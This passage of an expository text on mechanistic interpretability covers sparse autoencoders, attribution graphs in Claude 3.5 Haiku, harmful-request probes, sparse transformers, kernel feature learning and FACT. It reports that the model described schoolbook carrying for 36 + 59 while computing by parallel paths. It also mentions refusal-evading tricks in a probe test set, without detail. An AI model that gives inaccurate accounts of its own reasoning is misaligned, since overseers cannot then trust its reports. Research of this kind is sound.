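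x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each item d is a vector with as many entries as x. There are usually many more items than neurons. The constant b is the same for every x. The weight fᵢ is the strength of item i. A hidden unit computes it by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero.

In the standard version, gradient descent sets all these numbers to reduce

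loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

averaged over the recordings. The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is a penalty on the weights, and the researcher chooses λ to set its size. (Training also keeps the items at length 1. Otherwise it could avoid the penalty by making the weights tiny and the items long.)

Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero and the dictionary contains the items (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can write x as 3 times the first item plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstruct x exactly, so the loss is lower with the single item. Training therefore tends to produce items for patterns that often occur in the activations.

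K-means is the special case in which exactly one weight is 1, all the others are 0, b is zero, and items can have any length. The reconstruction is then a single item, dᵢ, and the loss is ‖x − dᵢ‖² + λ. The penalty λ is the same whichever item is active, so the best choice is the item nearest to x, and adding up the errors over all the data gives the k-means objective. The items are the cluster centres, and units can find the nearest one with weighted sums, as in the network form of k-means.

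A sparse autoencoder relaxes both restrictions. Several items can be active at once, as LDA lets an article mix several topics, and each active item can have any positive strength. One item can therefore represent both weak and strong versions of a feature, which k-means might put in different clusters.

Someone who knows k-means can understand most of what a sparse autoencoder does in about an hour, but they still won't know what feature 20,417 stands for. To find out, people (or, increasingly, other language models) read the passages in which the feature is most active and guess what those passages have in common.

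### Tracing a circuit

A dictionary shows which features are present at one layer but not how the model computed them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the input to a block of hidden units and is trained to reproduce the block's output as a sum of a few features. As with a sparse autoencoder, the loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty for using many features. In their version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that block and all later ones, which shortens the chains of steps people have to follow.

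A transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active at each token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. When transcoder features replaced all the hidden units in a smaller research model, the most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases. The test cases left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with over 80% confidence.

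To study one answer, the researchers add the remaining errors back as terms that nobody can interpret, and copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Each feature's total is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to an activation times a weight. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows between features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential ones, and people group the remaining features by meaning.

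*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Such experiments are necessary because the graph describes a replacement model, which might compute the same answer differently from the original.

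### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest of these cases because researchers can test every problem in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded how active each feature was just before the answer. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and one for the last digits of both numbers appears as evenly spaced dots.

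For 36 + 59, the model works on the last digit and the approximate size of the answer in parallel:

1. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings. This in turn activates features for a sum that ends in 5.
2. Features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". Another path works with intermediate precision.
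3. Later features combine these results. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

The researchers call the feature for the two endings a lookup table feature, because it acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the network needs this intermediate step. No single unit that reads the two numbers directly can detect every sum equal to 5 and nothing else. Before the threshold is applied, a unit's total is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second plus a constant. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, at least one of the other two totals must be positive too, so the unit also responds to a wrong sum.

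Changing the features in the original model mostly had the expected effects. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have given 92. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path.

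The lookup table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In another text, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is for adding 6 and 9, whereas someone who had named it from a few citations might have thought that it detected journals.

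When asked how it had got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers traced the answer again with the longer prompt and found the same parallel paths. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition from the many explanations in its training texts, while training separately formed the features that calculate the sum. People who want to know how a language model does something therefore can't simply ask it.

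Researchers don't yet know how this relates to the trigonometric method for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues cite concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found signs that language models represent numbers using clocks of several sizes. Many of the transcoder features fit that account, but some don't, such as a feature for numbers that start with 95.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model computed. People also can't simply read the weights between features, as they can with the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Millions of features share the same space, so some large weights connect features that are never active together, and these weights have no effect. Researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended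 circuit tracing in work published on Neuronpedia.

### Comparing dictionaries with simpler tools

If a dictionary contains a model's real concepts, it should be useful for tasks unrelated to interpretability. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported tests of sparse autoencoders on one such task, detecting harmful user requests.

The researchers compared two kinds of detector on activations from Gemma 2, a Google language model. The first, a *linear probe*, is a weighted sum of all the activations, trained on labelled requests as the spam filter was on labelled emails. The other is a weighted sum of only a few dictionary items. The researchers expected this second detector to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe that uses every activation can pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

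The detectors were trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from different sources. To get around a model's refusals, some harmful test requests used tricks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless test requests contained harmful text, for example with an instruction to repeat it in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new requests. A detector with a single dictionary item could not fit the training data. One with about 20 items could, but it did clearly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the reconstructions had lost relevant information.

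In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods could do about as well.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but they left open two explanations for the failure. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe succeeded by mixing many concepts and the dictionary correctly lacked a single feature for harmful intent. Or the model may have the concept and the autoencoder missed it. They said the lack of good results across many projects, rather than any single negative result, had persuaded them to change priorities.

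The researchers still consider dictionaries useful for exploring a model when people don't know what to look for. In their own data, dictionary items had revealed formatting differences between harmful and harmless requests, such as texts that ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences. If they hadn't found them, the probe might have relied on the brackets. Unlike dictionary items, a linear probe needs labelled examples of something that people have already thought of. The probe is also no easier to understand than the model. It is a weighted sum of thousands of unnamed activations, so it can detect harmful requests without showing what the model represents.

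### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders start from random numbers determined by a *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several on the same data with different seeds. On one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features in a dictionary appeared with every seed. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses.

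K-means also depends on its starting point, but its users can run it several times and keep the result with the lowest loss. This helps less with sparse autoencoders, because a low loss doesn't mean that the features are the ones the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

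Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, partly defend the method. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with another seed, for several models and kinds of autoencoder. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little, and most responded to rare details of wording. Groups of unstable features also covered much the same region of the activation space each time, even though their individual directions differed. Similarly, every position in a field can be described using north and east or north-east and south-east, and neither pair of directions is a property of the field.

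So a feature that autoencoders find with many different seeds is better evidence about a model than one they find with only one seed. This doesn't fully answer Korznikov and colleagues, because autoencoders could make the same mistake with every seed.

Heap and colleagues raised another problem in 2025 when they trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that scored about as well for readability as those from trained models. This can happen because a random network preserves some of the differences between its inputs, as DeepCluster showed. Texts about cooking share many words, so their activations may lie close together in any network, and an autoencoder can find a readable "cooking" feature even in an untrained model.

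Readable features are therefore weak evidence of what training produced. Experiments that change a feature and observe the model's behaviour provide much better evidence. A random transformer can't date an issue of *Polymer*, so it has no correct answer that an experiment could change from 1995 to 1998. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the best test of interpretability tools, as with microscopes, is whether they lead to discoveries. That seems reasonable as long as tests on the original model confirm the discoveries.

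### Transformers built to be readable

Researchers can train a model to be easier to interpret from the start, instead of looking for readable features in a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this by setting all but the largest entries in each table of weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

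The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while the remaining circuit still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the full model badly damaged performance, so the model depended on those parts.

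One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

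Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly uses two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model uses only one. The real model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause errors by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list.

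Predicting an unexpected mistake is good evidence of understanding, and better evidence than a plausible name for a neuron. But Gao and colleagues deliberately chose three simple-looking circuits to examine by hand, and each took about a day of work. Not every part of a circuit had a single meaning, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

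To get partly around this, they trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one and learned translations between the two models' activations. They then changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which made it more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when to end a line of code with a colon.

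A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined transformers whose weights are mostly zero. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of an ordinary language model. This is close to what Lipton called decomposability, and the sparse models have it because of how they were trained. Familiarity can't explain the difference, since sparse transformers are much newer than ordinary ones.

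### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's vocabulary instead of training a dictionary. Its Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model later produces, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes with each input.) If a pattern of activations tends to make "Texas" more likely at some later point, the lens labels it "Texas", even if the model isn't about to produce that word.

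This gives a pattern a name with a clear basis only if the vocabulary has a word for it. The researchers call the set of patterns that the lens finds the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces this distinction with the example of posture, which the brain adjusts without our noticing.

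In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. They helped develop global workspace theory, and Anthropic invited their commentary. Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions, so they were not entirely outside observers.

The distinction suggests another possible explanation for the model's false account of how it added 36 and 59. The features that do the addition may lie outside the J-space, so that the model can use them but can't report them. The addition study didn't test this. If this explanation is right, a lens based on words would also miss much of how the model adds.

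### Whether the subject matter is to blame

Critics of deep learning often call its models "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning huge tables of numbers that nobody can understand, and some conclude that people should build AI from other components. The online essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that a better alternative probably doesn't exist.

The essay begins by observing that all known general intelligence comes from large numbers of simple connected units. Evolution produced intelligent animals that way, and neural networks overtook the other methods that engineers had spent decades on. Artificial networks are the easiest of these systems to study. Brain cells fire at different times and are hard to measure, whereas a computer runs a network in fixed steps and can print every number. The essay concedes that this is not proof and that future networks could be easier to interpret.

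The essay mainly argues that a language model trained on everything people write has to represent the things people write about, including things that never existed. It predicts that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would also be very hard to interpret at first. On this view, language models are hard to interpret because of the human knowledge they contain, not because they are built from matrices. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar argument about the incompressible facts in an image network, and Wentworth reached a similar conclusion from the role of labels.

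The argument is convincing about size, because no model can store millions of unrelated facts in a few hundred numbers. It is less convincing about everything else that makes networks hard to interpret, for three reasons.

- Small subjects can also produce opaque networks. Addition on a clock face is about as simple as a subject can be, yet researchers still disagree about how networks do it. Their disagreement can't come from the complexity of human knowledge.
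- Models that predict equally well can differ in how readable they are. The sparse transformers matched ordinary ones in predicting code, but with much smaller circuits.
- Superposition depends on how a network stores its features as well as on how many there are. A library and a heap of torn pages can contain the same facts, but only the library lets a reader find them.

A defender could reply that sparse transformers are small, trained only on code and extremely compute-intensive. A readable model that needs 1,000 times as much compute may not be a real alternative for anyone who wants a capable one. This reply seems strong in practice, but it changes the claim, because the difficulty would then come partly from the compute needed to store knowledge in a readable form, which better training methods might reduce.

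The essay ends by comparing interpretability to astronomy before Kepler. Tycho Brahe's tables of the planets' positions looked like an inscrutable mass of numbers only because astronomers did not yet know the laws that Kepler later found behind them. However, the planets follow a few short laws, while a language model may contain some regular mechanisms, such as the one for adding last digits, alongside a vast number of facts that follow from no law.

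### Explanatory optimism

All this work assumes that neural networks contain something people can understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true.

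A demanding standard for explaining a model requires the explanation to match its intermediate activations, layer by layer, as well as predict its outputs, because two different procedures can give the same answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 gives the right answer for every sum but doesn't match the model's intermediate activations.

The case for optimism starts from the idea that the world has regularities. For instance, a pendulum's position follows from an equation and a starting point, so nobody has to record it at every moment. Training data contain such regularities, and a network that generalises must have captured some of them. The network's behaviour should then have a shorter description than a list of all its outputs. Memorised facts have no such description, so the conjecture doesn't cover them.

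A short description could still be impossible for people to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also stress that what counts as a good explanation depends on the concepts a person already has. If a network used a regularity that no human concept fits, people might not understand its algorithm even if it were compact. Gao and colleagues suggest that capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

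People can learn new concepts, though. High-low frequency detectors confused Olah's team until somebody thought of out-of-focus backgrounds, and then the detectors seemed simple. This is probably the best evidence for optimism. It also makes long study useful, because people who have studied many networks have more concepts for understanding the next one. But one idea explained those detectors, and no one knows how many a whole language model would require.

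How much people must understand also depends on what they want to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that nobody can interpret a neural network as such, only at a given scale of precision. The two paths for 36 + 59 explain why the model answers 95, but not why suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of 92. Someone who had to guarantee the model's arithmetic would need to know that too.

The conjecture is hard to refute in its general form, because an explanation that nobody has found might still exist. It becomes testable if someone specifies the network, the precision and the explanation's maximum length. The proofs by Wu and colleagues were roughly such a test, and about half of their small networks failed it.

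## Kernel machines that learn features

Nearly all the learned features described after the topic models came from neural networks trained by gradient descent. If a very different method learns the same features, neither the network nor gradient descent can be essential to them. Kernel machines are a good test of this because an ordinary one learns no features, but researchers have found one short extra step that makes it learn them.

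### Predicting from similar examples

A kernel machine weighs training examples according to their similarity to the new input. It resembles the spam filter that keeps every old email, except that every stored example contributes to the answer instead of only the most similar one. In kernel regression, the prediction for an input x is

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

The kernel k is a similarity formula that people choose in advance. The weights α are the numbers that make the prediction correct for every training example. A computer can find them directly, without gradient descent, by solving n linear equations with n unknowns.

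Suppose a bicycle shop records the temperature and the price of tea, which is irrelevant to hires, both as distances from their averages. On two warm days, (1, 1) and (1, −1), hires were 1 unit above average. On two cold days, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), they were 1 unit below. Let the similarity of two days be 2^(−d²/4), where d is the straight-line distance between them. Two days then have a similarity of ½ if they differ only in temperature or only in the price of tea, and ¼ if they differ in both. Solving the four equations, one for each day, gives a weight of 4/3 to each warm day and −4/3 to each cold one. The prediction for the first warm day is 4/3 × (1 + ½ − ½ − ¼) = 1, which is correct.

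Then, on another warm day, the price of tea jumps to 5. All four stored days are far from this one, with similarities of 1/16 or less, and the prediction is only 0.04. Tea is irrelevant, but training can't remove it from the similarity calculation because it adjusts only how much each *example* counts, not how much each *input* counts.

### Measuring which directions matter

The missing information is already in the fitted function, in its slopes. The gradient ∇f at a point is the list of slopes, one for each input. Multiplying this list by its own transpose gives a square table, where the entry in row i and column j is the slope for input i times the slope for input j. The *average gradient outer product*, or AGOP, is the average of these tables over the data:

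AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Take f(x) = x₁x₂ with three inputs, each an independent standard normal variable, so that each has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0), and the table at one point is

```
x₂²     x₁x₂    0
x₁x₂    x₁²     0
0       0       0
```

On average, x₁² and x₂² are 1 and x₁x₂ is 0, so the AGOP is

```
1   0   0
0   1   0
0   0   0
```

The third input has no effect, so it gets a zero. Averaging the gradients themselves would have given zero for all three inputs, because the positive and negative slopes cancel.

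The entries off the diagonal matter when inputs act together. If f(x) = x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, and the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere. Both inputs affect f, but raising them by the same amount doesn't change it. For any direction z, zᵀ(AGOP)z is the average squared slope in that direction, which here is 4 for (1, −1) and 0 for (1, 1). The matrix therefore ranks directions as well as single inputs, and its *eigenvectors* are the perpendicular directions in this ranking. *xRFM* (2025) compares using the AGOP to a "supervised" form of principal component analysis. Standard principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most, while the AGOP finds those in which the predictions vary most.

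### The recursive feature machine

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, used this matrix to build the *recursive feature machine*. (A later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2024.) The machine starts with the ordinary distance and repeats three steps:

1. Fit kernel regression to the training data.
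2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function and call it M.
3. Redefine the squared distance between x and z as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), and fit again.

In the shop's data, the first fit has a slope of 0.69 for temperature at each of the four days, and a slope of 0.23 or −0.23 for the price of tea. The temperature slope is steeper because the fit has to climb from −1 to 1 as the temperature rises. On warm days, the fit rises only slightly between the stored prices of tea, to about 1.12, and falls towards zero beyond them. The squared slope for temperature is nine times that for tea, and the off-diagonal entries cancel. If we divide M by its larger entry to keep the scale the same, tea counts one ninth as much as temperature in the next round. The table shows how this changes the prediction for the warm day with expensive tea.

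| Fit | Weight of temperature in the squared distance | Weight of tea | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Second | 1 | 1/9 | 0.64 |
| Third | 1 | 1/350 | 0.99 |

The first fit predicted badly, but its slopes still showed which input mattered. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves a general version of this for targets that depend on only a few of many directions. Given enough data, the matrix identifies those directions even when the first fit captures only the simplest part of the target and has a large error.

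Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the machine on 121 classification tasks from a standard collection of tabular datasets, which other researchers had used in 2014 to compare 179 methods.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% |
| Same kernel, no feature learning | 83.76% |
| Random forest (best of the 179) | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The recursive feature machine took 40 minutes for all the tasks, while the neural networks took 5 hours. Its higher score comes mostly from the kernel, since the ordinary kernel machine already scored over four points higher than the networks. Learning features added only 1.6 points, perhaps because tables with a few dozen well-chosen columns have few useless directions to remove.

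### The Neural Feature Ansatz

To compare a kernel machine's features with a network's, we need a matrix like M for the network. Let W be the table of weights in one layer, with a row for each unit. If two units compute 3x₁ and 4x₁ + x₂ before their fixed functions, then

```
W = 3  0        WᵀW = 25  4
    4  1               4  1
```

The diagonal of WᵀW gives the total squared weight on each input, 25 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The whole matrix determines how far apart two inputs are after the layer multiplies them by its weights, because ‖Wx − Wz‖² = (x − z)ᵀWᵀW(x − z). This is the distance formula of the recursive feature machine, with WᵀW in place of M.

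An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution. According to the *Neural Feature Ansatz*, every layer of a trained network satisfies

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)ˢ

where the gradients are those of the network's output with respect to the layer's inputs, and s is some positive power. In words, a layer gives large weights to the directions that most affect the output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues first proposed it with s = 1, and later papers mostly use ½.

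They trained networks with five hidden layers on the same 121 tasks, starting the first layer's weights close to zero so that random starting values would not hide the pattern. The median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. For networks that classified photographs of faces by features such as smiles or neckties, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97.

They also compared networks with recursive feature machines trained on the same faces. In twelve tasks, the most important direction in the network's first layer had a correlation above 0.99 with the most important direction in the kernel machine's matrix. The kernel machine learned these features without hidden units or gradient descent, so neither is necessary for learning them.

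For photographs, the diagonal of either matrix has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. One network was 90.79% accurate at classifying whether people were wearing lipstick, and its picture highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, but replacing the highlighted area around the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. Perhaps people who wear lipstick also tend to wear eye make-up. Another network classified photographs of trucks and planes. The researchers had added a small star to one corner of each photograph, in a different colour for each class, and the network relied only on the star.

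### Grokking without a network

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained recursive feature machines on modular addition, a task on which small networks show grokking. With a modulus of 61, the input has 122 entries. A 1 marks the first number, another 1 marks the second, and the other entries are 0.

Each fit solves its equations exactly, so the training error was zero in every round. For about the first eight rounds, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero and the test error hardly changed. Accuracy then rose quickly to 100%. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, weight decay seemed to drive the change from memorising to generalising. This kernel machine had no weight decay and no training error to reduce, so only the change in its features can explain the rise in accuracy.

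The matrix M changed steadily even while the test results stayed the same. Stripes gradually formed in the part that relates the first number to the second. In the final matrix, each entry in that part depends only on the difference between the two numbers, or in some cases on their sum, counted around the circle. Such a striped table, called *circulant*, is a mixture of waves around the circle, which links it to the sines and cosines in the network's solution. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable striped matrices carries out the same Fourier method that earlier work found in networks. The proof assumes that the machine has seen every pair and has a separate matrix for each possible answer, so it doesn't quite cover the machine in the experiment.

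Their networks also developed stripes. The correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP was between 0.92 and 0.96 for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

For multiplication, the matrix showed no obvious pattern until the researchers reordered its rows and columns. With a modulus of 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Putting the numbers in this order lets us multiply them by adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The stripes appeared after this kind of reordering. The kernel machine had learned a simple feature, but someone who did not know this part of number theory would have seen only noise.

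The exact values in the stripes don't matter much. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random striped matrix, an ordinary kernel machine learned the task at once and did better than the one that had to learn its features. Networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs also reached full accuracy within several hundred passes with the transformed inputs, but hadn't reached it after 3,000 with the usual ones.

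The algorithm can still fail in surprising ways. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained the machine on every sum modulo 61 except those that add a number to itself. It got 0% of the held-out sums right, although it had been trained on 3,660 of the 3,721 sums. When they removed one more training sum at random, accuracy on the held-out sums rose to 98%.

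The cause is the symmetry of the training set. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change a sum, and the full training set contains the mirror image of every sum, such as 8 + 5 for 5 + 8. The machine's matrix comes to encode this swap, which doesn't help with 5 + 5 because 5 + 5 is its own mirror image. Removing one sum from a mirrored pair breaks the symmetry, but removing both preserves it, and accuracy stayed near zero however many such pairs the researchers removed. The machine failed even when only one sum was missing from training, because every sum is its own mirror image under some swap. For 5 + 8, that swap also moves 3 from the second number to the first.

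The size of the effect depended on the kernel. With a kernel based on squared products instead of distances, removing 100 random sums raised accuracy to only 62%, and removing 200 raised it to 91%. Tomàs and colleagues knew every step of the algorithm, and two of them had worked on the earlier study, but they needed experiments to find out when the algorithm fails.

### A condition that holds when training stops

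The Neural Feature Ansatz began as an observation with no general explanation. In *Feature Learning as Alignment*, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) looked for one in how weights and gradients align during training. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) instead derived a similar formula, in a few lines, from what must be true when training has stopped.

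With weight decay, gradient descent reduces the average error plus (λ/2)‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the decay. For training example i, let hᵢ be the layer's inputs and gᵢ the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's outputs, Whᵢ. Changing a weight changes an output in proportion to the corresponding input, so the gradient of the error with respect to W is gᵢhᵢᵀ. (In the spam filter's update rule, the same product appeared as the error times the input.) Training stops when the total gradient is zero:

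λW + (1/n) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Now multiply from the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's *inputs*, which we can call eᵢ. Rearranging gives the *Features at Convergence Theorem*, or FACT:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ eᵢhᵢᵀ

We can check the equation on a model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, and a single training example, x = 2 and y = 5. Let the error be ½(y − wx)² and λ be 1. With weight decay included, the gradient with respect to w is −2(5 − 2w) + w, which is zero at w = 2. The model then predicts 4 instead of 5, because the decay keeps the weight below 2.5. The gradient of the error with respect to x is −(5 − 4) × 2 = −2, so the right-hand side is −(−2 × 2) = 4, which equals w².

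The example also shows why the theorem holds. Weight decay constantly shrinks every weight, and only the remaining errors on the training data can counteract this shrinkage. If using an input does nothing to reduce those errors, the weights on that input decay to zero.

### Where the two formulas agree and where they don't

FACT multiplies the gradient of the error by the layer's input, while the AGOP multiplies the gradient of the output by itself. They usually give similar results. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with FACT in a recursive feature machine and tested both versions on 120 of the tables. Average accuracy was 85.22% with FACT, 85.10% with the AGOP and 83.71% without feature learning. The FACT version also showed grokking and learned stripes on modular addition. In another task, 2, 3 or 4 of the 50 inputs were chosen, and the label depended on whether an even number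 of those were negative. Both versions found the chosen inputs.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues explained the agreement for a common class of kernels. If they multiply FACT by M, both matrices become sums over the same pairs of training examples. The sums differ only in the weight they give each pair, and both give more weight to pairs of similar examples. On modular addition, the two sets of weights were almost exactly proportional.

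They also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails. The target is

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

and nearly every example is the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). Only one example in 100,000 has other values, with each input drawn from 0, 1 and 2. At the common point, the slopes are 0.02 for x₁ and x₂ and zero for x₃ and x₄. The AGOP therefore has about 0.0004 on the diagonal for each of the first two inputs and about 0.00002 for each of the others. But a network needs large weights on x₃ and x₄ to produce their product, however rarely it is needed. In the network with the smallest weights that computes this function exactly, using units that square their totals, WᵀW has about 0.06 on the diagonal for x₁ and x₂ and 0.79 for x₃ and x₄. When the researchers trained a small network on these data, the similarity to WᵀW was 0.994 for FACT and less than 0.068 for the AGOP, on a scale where 1 means proportional.

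These data are contrived, but the ansatz can fail on ordinary ones too. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). A network with two units computes this exactly, with a weight of 1 from each input to its own unit, so WᵀW has zeros off the diagonal. If each input is equally likely to be positive or negative, both slopes are 1 in a quarter of all cases. The AGOP is then

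```
½   ¼
¼   ½
```

and no positive power of this matrix has zeros off the diagonal.

Tansley and colleagues also show that the right power of the AGOP depends on the network's depth, whereas FACT has no power to adjust. Suppose a linear network has three layers, each of which doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged. The outputs are 8x₁ and x₂, so the diagonal of the AGOP is 64 and 1, while that of WᵀW in the first layer is 4 and 1. The two match if we take the cube root of the AGOP. For linear networks with L layers, they prove that the power is 1/L if neighbouring layers start in balance, and that weight decay brings unbalanced layers into balance over time.

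However, FACT explains less than its near-perfect agreement suggests. It follows from training having stopped, so it would hold for good and useless features alike. Calculating the right-hand side of either FACT or the ansatz requires the finished network. But the recursive feature machine, using either formula, starts from the data alone and produces features that can be compared with a network's. This is a real prediction, because the theorem about stopped training didn't guarantee that the features would match.

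Boix-Adsera and colleagues describe other limits. The theorem requires weight decay. On image networks, FACT matched the weights poorly for most of training, and the agreement rose sharply to near-perfect only at the end, so FACT explains little about how features form during training. On the task with 50 inputs, the kernel version became unstable if they kept running it after it had found the solution.

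### What a direction stands for

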